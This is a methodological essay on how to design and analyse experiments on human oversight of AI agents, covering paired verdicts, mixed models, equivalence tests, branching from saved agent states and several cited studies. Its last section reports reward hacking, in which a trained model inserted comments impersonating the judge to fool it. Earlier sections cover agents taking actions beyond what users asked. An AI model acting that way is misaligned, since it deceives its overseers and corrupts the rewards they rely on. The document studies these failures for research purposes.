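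With so few participants, one person can strongly affect the result. One participant scored 50 percent with the dashboard. If that person's AgentGUI score matched the average of 93 percent, they alone would account for about two-fifths of the total improvement in accuracy. After seeing the data, the researchers also removed a question that turned out to have no correct answer and accepted more answers for two others. These corrections are reasonable, but with a sample this small, even minor changes can noticeably shift a p-value of 0.031.

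Each person read a different research task in each interface, so their difference between interfaces also includes the difference between the tasks. Balancing the assignments removes the task difference from the average but not from the individual differences, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The test accounts for variation between people but not between runs, so it provides more evidence about how other people would read these four runs than about how they would read new ones.

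### Why the accuracy differences were less clear

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it found a large difference in accuracy. The researchers showed 20 people excerpts from ten coding-agent runs, either as plain text logs or as diagrams of the agent's steps. Each excerpt had one multiple-choice question about what the agent did, where an error occurred or what caused it. Each of the two versions of the questionnaire had five excerpts in each format, and the formats were switched between versions, so every excerpt appeared in both formats but no one saw the same excerpt twice.

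| Experiment | People | Answers per display | Average time, old and new display | Accuracy, old and new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, balanced tasks | 12 | 48 | 233 and 221 seconds (interval includes zero) | 73% and 77% (interval includes zero) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 56 | 168 and 130 seconds (p < 0.001) | 75% and 82% (p = 0.29) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | About 115 | 145 and 90 seconds (p = 0.023) | 80% and 93% (p = 0.031) |
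| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 100 and 44 seconds (p < 0.001) | 76% and 95% (p < 0.01) |

Time is easier to measure precisely than accuracy because every trial provides a number of seconds, while a verdict is only right or wrong. In the HANSEL experiment, the 37-second saving was about two-thirds of the standard deviation in time between trials. The 7-point gain in accuracy was only about a sixth of the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result. The 112 trials could therefore easily detect the time saving but had little chance of detecting the gain in accuracy.

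No one judged an episode under both displays, but we can match each HANSEL answer with someone else's baseline answer on the same episode, which gives at most 56 pairs. HANSEL had 46 correct answers and the baseline had 42, so the discordant pairs, in which only one answer is correct, must favour HANSEL by four. In the best case, there would be only four discordant pairs, all favouring HANSEL. The exact McNemar test would then give a p-value of 0.125, and the less conservative mid-p test that Fagerland and colleagues recommend would give 0.0625. No way of matching the answers could have made the difference significant at the 0.05 level with either test.

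The real number of discordant pairs was probably higher. When the agent was right, nearly everyone submitted the right answer, so we would expect only about four discordant pairs among those 28. When the agent was wrong, about a third of the answers were incorrect, so we would expect about 13 more, or about 17 in total. These estimates assume that two people's answers are unrelated apart from whether the agent was right. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* suggests using exact probabilities when there are fewer than about 20 discordant pairs, as here. With 17 pairs, the result would be significant only if at least 13 favoured HANSEL. That would be nine more than favoured the other condition, a gain in accuracy of 16 points.

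The balanced experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had even less chance of finding a difference in how many errors people caught, because it had only 24 wrong outputs per display to compare. If the two verdicts in each pair were unrelated, about 12 of the 24 pairs would be discordant, and at least ten of those would have to favour the new display for the experiment to detect an improvement. The new display would therefore have to raise the share of errors caught by about 33 percentage points.

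Almost everyone accepts correct outputs. Judges accepted 46 of 48 across both displays. Half the verdicts in this experiment, and half in the HANSEL experiment, were on correct outputs, so they provided almost no information about which display was better for catching errors. A team still needs some correct outputs, because judges would otherwise soon learn to reject everything, and because the team needs to know how often they reject good work. But it can include more wrong outputs than correct ones, or choose errors that people catch about half the time.

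Yan and colleagues collected more answers and found a much larger effect. With about 100 pairs and a gain of 19 points, at least 19 pairs must be discordant. If the paired answers were unrelated, there would be about 27 discordant pairs, 23 favouring the diagram and four favouring the log, a split very unlikely to occur by chance. Zhao and colleagues also collected many answers per person, which made each person's average more precise, but their test still had a sample of eight people.

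In the two experiments with clear gains in accuracy, participants answered specific questions whose answers were in the record. Displays may be better at helping people find a fact than at helping them judge whether a whole task succeeded. For example, someone looking for the step that took longest can read it off a good timeline, but someone judging the dog genome link has to think to check the version.

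People can also compensate for a poor display by working longer. Zhang and colleagues' participants often repeated the agent's work in their own browser when they had only the baseline display. People finished without leaving the tool in 23 of the 46 correct HANSEL trials, compared with 2 of the 42 correct baseline trials. Many participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' balanced experiment also did the task themselves, and the researchers suggest that this may have evened out accuracy between the displays. In both experiments, some of the benefit of a better display could therefore appear as saved time instead of higher accuracy.

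In everyday use, people might not make that effort. Participants in both experiments knew that the researchers were watching and wanted correct answers. Someone checking a restaurant booking at home might glance at the list of steps and accept it, in which case the display could affect accuracy much more.

### Single looks at short episodes

None of these experiments had the same person judge the same episode twice. This kept a first look from influencing a second, but the experiments therefore provide no evidence on how large that influence would be for agent episodes. Their comparisons also still include variation from how well particular judges suit particular episodes.

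The episodes were also short. Zhang and colleagues chose their eight from 96 web-agent runs that averaged about 12 steps, and Zhao and colleagues' runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. Zhao and colleagues note that agents can now work for hours or days.

A judge can check a museum calculation by redoing it in a few minutes, but redoing a day's work would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Without that option, people may depend much more on the display, so differences in accuracy could be larger than in these experiments. They could also be smaller if the work is so long that people miss most errors whatever the display.

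A team would need about 460 pairs, or 920 verdicts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 7 points if discordant verdicts were as common as in the HANSEL estimate. Judging them would take roughly 40 hours at HANSEL's pace of two to three minutes per verdict, or 1,840 hours at two hours per verdict, the figure that Pisupati and colleagues cite for annotating a software run.

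## How should paired judgments be analysed?

If 12 judges each assess 24 episodes both unaided and with an AI critique, the team gets 288 pairs of verdicts, but the pairs are not independent. A judge who uses critiques well tends to improve on many episodes, and a misleading critique tends to mislead everyone who reads it. An analysis that treats the pairs as independent makes the result look more precise than it is.

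### Twelve judges and 24 episodes

Suppose judges are right only with the critique in 55 of the 288 pairs and right only without it in 32. The critique then improves accuracy by 23/288, or 8.0 percentage points. The gain varies with a standard deviation of 6 points across judges and 20 points across episodes, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 50 points per pair. A pooled analysis divides all three variances by the number of pairs:

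pooled standard error = √((6² + 20² + 50²)/288) = 3.2 points

This would be right if every pair came from a new judge and a new episode. With only 12 judges and 24 episodes, the correct formula is

standard error = √(6²/12 + 20²/24 + 50²/288) = √(3.0 + 16.7 + 8.7) = 5.3 points

The gain is 2.5 standard errors from zero in the pooled analysis (p ≈ 0.01) but only 1.5 in the correct one (p ≈ 0.15). If critiques made no difference on average, the pooled analysis would still give a significant result about 24 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. McNemar's test has the same problem if the team applies it to all 288 pairs.

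More than half of the variance comes from the episodes, so adding judges helps much less than adding episodes:

| Judges | Episodes | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 288 | 5.3 points |
| 24 | 24 | 576 | 4.7 points |
| Unlimited | 24 | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 12 | 48 | 576 | 4.0 points |
| 12 | 48, with each judge reading half | 288 | 4.5 points |

The last row requires no more reading than the first, only 24 more labelled episodes.

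The pooled analysis becomes more misleading as episodes are added, because the variation between the 12 judges doesn't shrink. With 240 episodes, it would give a standard error of 1.0 point when the correct figure is 2.4. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes the same problem in evaluations that use model judges. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than corrected ones that included the choice of judge and prompt.

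In one of those applications, which rated the safety of 141 chatbot responses, differences between the three model judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, more than differences between items did. Using three judges and three prompts, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49 percent. But Messing was estimating an average rating, which depends on how strict the judges are. Strictness largely cancels when the same judge works under both conditions, so a team planning a paired experiment should use a pilot to measure variation in the gain rather than in the ratings.

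### The mixed model

In practice, the team doesn't know the three standard deviations and has to estimate them along with the gain. A mixed model does both. It combines fixed effects, which are single numbers such as the average gain, with random effects, which differ from one judge or episode to the next. For judge j and episode e, the model is

y = μ + (Δ + u_j + v_e) × c + β × t + a_j + b_e + f_je + ε

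where

- y is the score, and μ is the overall average
- c is the condition, coded −½ for unaided and +½ for the critique
- t is the period, coded −½ for the first look and +½ for the second
- Δ is the average gain from the critique, and β is the period effect
- u_j and v_e are how far the gain for this judge and on this episode differs from the average
- a_j is the judge's general skill, b_e is how easy the episode is, and f_je is the fit between them
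- ε is the noise in a single verdict.

In the example, the standard deviation is 6 points for u_j and 20 points for v_e. Including β corrects for practice and fatigue, as the AB/BA estimator does, but it doesn't correct for differential carryover.

Judd and colleagues advise centring the condition codes on zero. If the team used 0 and 1 instead, a_j would measure differences in skill only under the condition coded 0. They also give code for fitting such models. Adapted to this experiment, with one row of data per verdict, the command in the statistics language R is

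`lmer(score ~ condition + look + (condition | judge) + (condition | episode) + (1 | judge:episode))`

The terms u_j and v_e are easy to leave out. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which tests whether AI-written explanations help people and models make judgments, uses mixed models with a random intercept for each item. This intercept corresponds to b_e and lets items differ in difficulty but not in how much an explanation helps. In the 12-by-24 example, leaving out u_j and v_e would return the standard error to about 3.2 points.

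The data can support both terms here, because each judge assesses 24 episodes under each condition and each episode has 12 judges. But each judge gives only one pair of verdicts per episode, which is not enough to show whether a critique was especially useful to one judge on one episode, as Barr (2013) explains in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*.

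Judd and colleagues describe another mistake, which is to tell the software that items are nested within people when everyone saw the same items. The model then treats episode 37 as a different episode for each judge and does not account for what their verdicts on it have in common.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, researchers often use a logistic version of the model, which estimates the change in the odds of being right. Going from 70 to 80 percent accuracy multiplies the odds by 1.7. The same multiplier would raise accuracy from 50 to 63 percent on a hard episode but only from 95 to 97 percent on an easy one. A constant multiplier can describe the data better than a constant gain in percentage points. However, few readers can interpret an odds ratio, so the team should also convert the result to an average gain in percentage points.

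### Which judges and episodes the result covers

The mixed model above treats episodes as random, meaning that the 24 are a sample and the team wants to know about others like them. If the team treats them as fixed, the conclusion holds for those 24 episodes only. The same choice applies to judges, and it changes the standard error:

| The conclusion covers | Formula | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
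| Only these judges and these episodes | √(50²/288) | 2.9 points |
| Other judges, but only these episodes | √(6²/12 + 50²/288) | 3.4 points |
| Other episodes, but only these judges | √(20²/24 + 50²/288) | 5.0 points |
| Other judges and other episodes | √(6²/12 + 20²/24 + 50²/288) | 5.3 points |

A team can treat episodes as fixed without meaning to. This happens if it calculates each judge's average gain and runs a t-test on the 12 averages. Every average includes the same 24 episodes, so the standard error of 3.4 points leaves out the uncertainty from which episodes were chosen, even though a sample size of only 12 may make the test look cautious. The 8-point gain is significant by this test, but only as a claim about those 24 episodes.

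*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. *New Report*, an announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the benchmark) and generalized accuracy (on the wider set of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

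Messing treats model judges as fixed, because researchers usually deliberately choose a particular model. Treating episodes as fixed is harder to justify, because a team usually wants conclusions that apply beyond the runs it recorded.

Even with random episodes, the result applies only to the kind of episode the team sampled. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) presents a statistical model of 29,923 agent results, with one term for how well each language model suits a benchmark and another for how well it suits the software that runs it as an agent. If all 24 episodes come from one agent, recording more of its runs won't show whether critiques help people check a different agent.

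Averaging also changes standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by a standard deviation. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words. The difference between conditions was about 16 milliseconds. Its effect size was 0.87 when they averaged over words for each person, 1.24 when they averaged over people for each word, and 0.09 in a mixed model of the individual responses. With 20 words per person, the 0.87 would have been 0.19. Differences in percentage points are therefore easier to compare between oversight experiments of different sizes than standardised effect sizes are.

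### Several episodes from one task

Episodes from the same task form a cluster, because a critique that helps on one run may help on the others for the same reason. Suppose the 24 episodes are three runs on each of eight tasks, and half of the between-episode variance in gains comes from the task. The episodes' contribution to the variance is then 200/8 + 200/24 = 33.3 instead of 16.7, and the standard error rises from 5.3 to 6.7 points. The team can account for this by adding `(condition | task)` to the model.

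Allowing for clustering can increase standard errors greatly or hardly at all. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but increased it by only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game-programming agents, has 84 tasks built on 11 shared game files. Allowing for the shared files increased its standard errors by only 6 percent on average.

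Those figures are for single models' scores. In a paired comparison, only similarity in the gains matters, so Miller's formula for paired data uses the differences between scores.

### Small experiments

Small samples are common when each participant takes part in both conditions. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials* (Mills, Chan and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 116 medical crossover trials and found a median of 15 participants. With so few participants, the variance estimates are uncertain, so intervals need to be wider. In the 12-by-24 example, a standard correction widens the 95 percent interval from ±10.4 points to ±11.1.

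Without such a correction, intervals tend to be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly in small samples.

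The normal approximation fails completely when there are no discordant episodes. If a judge is either right under both conditions or wrong under both on each of 20 episodes, the estimated gain and its standard error are both zero. But a true discordance rate of up to about 14 percent would produce this result at least one time in 20. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for small or complicated evaluations.

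A permutation test, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used, avoids the normal approximation. The test should reshuffle only what the team randomised. In the earlier schedule for four judges, judges 1 and 2 read the episodes in the same order but under opposite conditions. If the team tossed a coin to decide which judge got which schedule, the test should swap all of their condition labels together. Twelve judges form six such pairs, which gives 2⁶, or 64, assignments and a smallest possible two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.03. Reshuffling each of the 288 verdict pairs separately would produce much smaller p-values, but that would amount to the pooled analysis.

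Recent evaluations of AI agents reshuffle in blocks for the same reason:

| Evaluation | What the test reshuffles together | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| *FDE-Bench* (2026), on configuring software environments | All tasks in a family that shares files | 14 |
| *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), on coding agents' memory | Three runs of the same test situation | 60 |

*FDE-Bench* compares two Gemini models on 14 families, so there are 16,384 ways to assign the two models' labels within families. Only 24 of these gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.0015. The families were not randomised, so the test has to assume that the labels would be interchangeable within each family if the models performed equally well.

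The choice of block also determines what the result generalises to. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight or nine people worked with and without AI, and each person is a block. The test therefore supports conclusions about other people but not about other medical recordings.

### Missing second judgments

In same-judge pairing, some judges will drop out or run out of time before their second looks. A mixed model can still use their first verdicts, but Judd and colleagues warn that the estimate is unbiased only if verdicts are missing at random, an assumption they consider highly dubious. For example, judges may skip the longest episodes, and those may be the ones where a critique helps most.

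A simple check is to fill in the missing verdicts in the most and least favourable ways. Suppose 20 of the 288 second verdicts are missing. Each one can change the estimated gain by 1/288, or 0.35 percentage points, so the two extremes are 6.9 percentage points apart. If the critique looks useful even in the worst case, the missing verdicts don't change that conclusion. The team can also compare the result with the first-look estimate, which needs no second verdicts.

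### Claims of no difference

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two conditions are equally good. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports paired comparisons of ways to improve a model's answers. In one comparison, six tasks improved and none got worse, which gives an exact p-value of 0.03, or 0.125 after correction for the four planned comparisons. The paper concludes that the result "leaves uncertainty rather than establishing equivalence".

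To support a claim of no difference, a team first has to set an equivalence bound, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The team can claim equivalence at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the bound. The interval is 90 percent because the team is running two one-sided tests at 5 percent each, one to rule out a benefit larger than the bound and one to rule out a harm larger than the bound. If the team only needs to show that a cheaper critique isn't much worse than an expensive one, it needs only the second test. *Study design*, a review of medical research methods, calls this a non-inferiority trial.

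In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether ways of making a language model cheaper to run made its answers worse. A model judge rated the answers on a seven-point scale, and before the experiment Kaplan set a bound of 0.3 points on the difference in ratings. With 220 prompts, the intervals were narrow enough to show that storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision made no difference larger than this.

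The experiment, with 12 judges and 24 episodes, is far too small to support a useful claim of equivalence. Even if the observed gain were exactly zero, the 90 percent interval would run from about −9 to +9 points. If there is truly no difference, the standard error must be about 1.7 points to give an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. Variation between judges alone contributes slightly more than that when there are only 12, so no number of episodes would be enough. With 24 judges, the team would need about 355 episodes, or 17,000 verdicts.

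Judges who remember an episode can also make the two conditions look equivalent when they aren't, because repeating their earlier verdicts shrinks both the estimated gain and its standard error. A team that wants to show no difference should therefore have different judges assess each episode under the two conditions.

If a team didn't set a bound in advance, it can report the largest difference consistent with the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent interval. It also gives the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the 12-by-24 example, that is about 15 points.

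### Running a condition against itself

In a null comparison, the team runs one condition twice and analyses the results as though they came from two conditions. The true difference is zero, so a clear difference means something is wrong with the experiment, and the spread of the results measures the noise.

In the work on cheaper models, Kaplan ran a null comparison by sampling two answers to each prompt from the unmodified model. The average difference in rating was −0.05, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.08. Having the judge rate some answers twice showed that its inconsistency accounted for only about 8 percent of the variance in a paired score, so a more consistent judge would have added little precision. In an oversight experiment, the recorded episode stays the same, so a null comparison measures only the noise in judging it.

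To estimate how much disagreement between conditions is noise, a team could have a model judge assess 100 episodes unaided twice, each time with an empty context. If the two unaided runs differ on 14 episodes, and an unaided run and the critique condition differ on 26, roughly half of the 26 differences may be due to noise. Repeating the unaided run doesn't work with the same human judges, because they may remember the episodes. The team can instead have two randomly assigned groups judge the same episodes unaided, although the comparison will then include differences between the groups.

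Kaplan also used a second kind of null comparison to find software faults. It ran the model through a faster procedure, in which a smaller model drafts the text and the full model accepts or replaces each piece. In theory, this leaves the probabilities of different answers unchanged. During development, the comparison revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. An oversight team could similarly run the critique condition's software without the critique, so that the judge receives exactly the same prompt as in the unaided condition.

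The interval from a null comparison will exclude zero about one time in 20 by chance. In the research on drift, Kaplan ran a null comparison for each of 40 model configurations, and two of the intervals excluded zero, as expected.

### What to report

Readers need to know who judged what, and in which order, before they can interpret a paired result. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical trials that randomise groups of people, asks researchers to describe the sequences, the number of groups assigned to each and the length of any washout. It also asks whether the people assessed in each period were the same, and whether the researchers considered carryover. For the 12-by-24 experiment, a report might include the following:

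| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Assignment table | The condition and session in which each of the 12 judges read each of the 24 episodes |
| Order | 144 pairs unaided first, 144 with the critique first |
| Delay between looks | Median 42 days, range 38 to 51 |
| Gain from both looks | 8.0 points, standard error 5.3 |
| Gain from first looks only | 9.7 points, standard error 6.3 |
| Discordant pairs | 55 right only with the critique, 32 right only unaided |
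| Missing verdicts | None |

The report should give the two estimates side by side and mark the main one. If the gain is much smaller when estimated from both looks than from first looks alone, this may be a sign of carryover, although the difference in this example is well within what chance could produce.

The team should also state whether it treated judges and episodes as random effects, and how many tasks the episodes came from. Miller recommends also reporting the correlation between the two sets of scores, which helps others plan their own experiments.

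Counts of discordant pairs are more useful if the team reports them separately for each order and for defective and sound work. When several judges assess each episode, readers also need the counts for each episode, because 55 pairs spread over 20 episodes are stronger evidence than 55 from five. The simplest solution is to publish every verdict. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* does this in a table of each task's result under each method.

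## When can the same episode not be reused?

A team can reuse a recorded episode only if the oversight condition takes effect after the agent has finished. An AI critique of a completed patch meets this requirement, because the patch stays the same whoever reads it. If the overseer can interrupt the agent, answer its questions or approve its steps, the overseer affects the run, so each condition produces its own episodes.

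Much everyday oversight happens before the agent finishes. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Only the review can be done on a finished episode. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) analyses runs in which people took over from a web agent partway through and sometimes handed control back, so the record mixes human and agent actions.

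Judge accuracy, measured as the share of defects caught, can also be misleading when overseers act during the run. Suppose 50 of 100 unattended runs end in a defective patch, of which 20 crash visibly and 30 have a silent bug. Reviewers catch all 20 crashes and 10 of the silent bugs, or 60 percent of the defects. If live overseers get the agent to fix every crash and nothing else changes, reviewers will catch 10 of the remaining 30 defects, or 33 percent. Yet the team has 20 more good patches and still accepts the same 20 bad ones. The team should therefore compare how often tasks end well and how often reviewers accept a bad result.

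Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both static and interactive debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debates were about stories, as in Michael and colleagues' study, but the debaters were language models. In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript, which can be reused. Model judges assessed each static transcript twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, to reduce the effect of position. In interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round, and the debaters saw these before continuing, so the transcript depends on the judge who took part.

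*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests, and describes this as consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings. Static transcripts may therefore be a reasonable substitute for interactive debates, where the judge's questions can't change which answer is correct. Someone overseeing an agent, however, can change the work itself.

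### Fresh runs of the same task

The simplest substitute is same-task pairing, although one condition may then get luckier runs than the other.

Suppose tasks account for 30 percent of the variance in scores, differences between runs of the same task for 20 percent, and everything else, including noise in the judgments, for 50 percent. Same-task pairing removes the 30 percent due to tasks. Same-episode pairing removes 50 percent, because the conditions share both the task and the run. With judges who are right 70 percent of the time under one condition and 80 percent under the other, the variance formula gives these results:

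| | Variance removed | Standard error with 100 verdicts per condition | Verdicts per condition for a standard error of 4.3 points | Episodes to run and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | None | 6.1 points | 200 | 400 |
| Same-task pairing | 30% | 5.1 points | 140 | 280 |
| Same-episode pairing | 50% | 4.3 points | 100 | 100 |

A team can repeat some tasks to estimate how much of the variance in success comes from differences between runs of the same task. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives results for an agent that attempted each of 812 web tasks three times. It succeeded at least once on 65.4 percent of tasks and all three times on 43.3 percent, so its results were mixed on about 22 percent. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), and three runs give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p). The average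 variance between runs is therefore 0.221 divided by 3, or 0.074. The total variance is 0.248, since the agent succeeded 54.8 percent of the time overall. Differences between runs account for about 30 percent of that total, and differences between tasks account for the other 70 percent.

Runs can account for a much smaller share of the variance when the agent is consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The agent fully succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on six. By a similar calculation, runs account for about 7 percent of the variance. These shares describe the agent's success, not how hard its failures are to spot. Runs can also differ in quality when there is no single right result. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs faster, the same agent's reward on the same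 task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

An agent's runs can differ even when its temperature is set to zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 software issues, using 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature. Each combination attempted the full set ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied between attempts at temperature zero, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests.

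Runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of their text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) about a Django issue, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched more widely and solved the issue.

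### Restarting from a saved state

Branching lets the conditions share part of a run. The team saves the agent's state just before the overseer acts, then restarts it from there under each condition. Everything before the branch is the same, but chance still affects each run separately afterward. In the example above, branching would remove between 30 and 50 percent of the variance. The later the branch, the more the conditions share, from little more than the task to almost the whole run.

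What the team needs to save depends on the agent:

- For a coding agent, the files and the conversation up to that point may be enough. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves both after each turn. It doesn't need to save the computer's memory because every command finishes within its turn and the agent can't leave programs running. Each branch gets its own copy of the files, so the branches can't affect one another.
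- For a browser agent, the team also needs to save the running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes saving the browser's memory along with the files and the agent's context. Network connections close and reopen when a branch starts, and outside services may behave differently the next time.
- A model overseer's context can be saved too, but a human overseer's memory can't, so different people should oversee the continuations.

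If the overseer makes only one comment, the team can record it and reuse it in many continuations of the episode without taking more of the overseer's time. This measures the effect of the comment, but not whether the overseer would have noticed the problem at that moment.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) used branching to test how well agents recover from errors, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They saved 129 states, each just after an agent had made an error. Twelve models then continued from these states under four conditions: with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of the error, or with guidance on repairing it. Two of the models ran on only 75 of the states, giving a total of 5,760 continuations. The software checked each restored state before the model continued, and simulated users generated new responses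 to the model's actions.

Models corrected about 2 percent of errors under each of the first three conditions and 11 percent with repair guidance. They corrected the error and met the other requirements, such as finishing the task, in 2 percent of continuations without help and 5 percent with repair guidance. Differences in error difficulty can't explain these results, because all four conditions started from the same errors. But every saved state contained an error, so the experiment can't show how an agent reacts to a false warning. A team testing live critiques should also branch from points where the agent has done nothing wrong.

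Dokme and colleagues' main experiment ran one continuation for each combination of model, state and condition. This can support conclusions about averages over many states, but it provides very little information about any one state. Suppose that, from a particular state, an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time after an overseer's comment and 30 percent of the time without it. With one continuation per condition, the two outcomes would match half the time, and the comment would look harmful 15 percent of the time. The team would need about 90 continuations per condition from that state to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

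More continuations also make averages more precise. Across 100 states like this one, the standard error would be 6.8 points with one continuation per condition and 3.0 with five. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) similarly argues that researchers should repeatedly resample the text that follows part of a language model's written reasoning to measure how much that part affects the outcome.

### Recorded and scripted agents

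Researchers can also keep the agent's behaviour fixed and ask people to respond as though it were live. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Operator, OpenAI's web agent, in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Each of their 16 tasks used a website with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. A Latin square balanced the order of tasks and conditions.

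The overseers watched recorded videos, which Tang and colleagues chose partly to avoid variation in the agent's output. They could pause the video, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the task. They couldn't change what Operator did next.

People avoided the dark pattern 72 percent of the time alone and 85 percent when overseeing Operator, averaged over the 16 tasks. Avoidance was higher with oversight on 10 tasks, unchanged on four where everyone already avoided the pattern, and lower on two, although Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped on 14. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so the results for single tasks are imprecise. When overseeing, people also reported noticing fewer dark patterns and often paid attention only to what the agent had selected.

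Some of the improvement may have come from Operator itself. When Tang and colleagues tested it without an overseer, it avoided the dark pattern on 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those 11 tasks, average avoidance rose from 90 percent when people worked alone to 98 percent when they oversaw Operator. On the other five, where more depended on the overseer, it rose from 33 to 54 percent. Overseers also often skipped a task when Operator did something unexpected, which could count as avoiding the dark pattern even though the task was left undone.

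A scripted agent gives people more decisions to make. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each of four kinds of action.

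People who had to approve each action blocked 60 percent of the seven unrequested ones, compared with 40 percent for people who set rules. Most rules required the agent to ask, and people then usually said yes. Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group that set rules, so the groups weren't fully randomised. The agent followed the same script in all three groups, whatever people decided. A real agent that couldn't buy a lounge pass might look for another way to get one, and this design can't show which kind of oversight would handle that best.

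### Agents trained on the judgments

Even when a condition acts only after the agent has finished, recorded episodes show how well it works only on the agent that produced them. If a team uses the judgments as training rewards, the agent will change, and it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic made judges' verdicts on fixed answers more accurate for three of five pairs of models, but warns that more accurate verdicts don't guarantee that training will produce a better model.

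In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The judge saw only the solution in one condition and also saw a critique of it in the other. The model being trained wrote the critique, and it earned a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution.

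The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement. They tracked three things on problems kept out of training:

| Measure | Judge alone | Judge with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the judge | Kept rising | Rose less |
| Correlation between verdicts and correct answers | Fell steadily | Stayed stable for much longer |
| Share of problems solved correctly | Peaked at 72.6%, then fell | Peaked at 74.7% and mostly stayed there |

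A model rewarded directly for correct answers peaked at 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. All three measures are necessary because reward alone would have made the judge without a critic look successful while the model was getting worse. The Matthews correlation coefficient is also a better guide than the judge's accuracy, which can rise just because the model solves more problems.

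Episodes recorded before training would not have shown how the model learned to fool the judge. When trained without a critic, the model began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60 percent of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

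Critics change during training too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. A team that tests a condition with today's helpful critiques may therefore learn little about critiques from a model trained to win.

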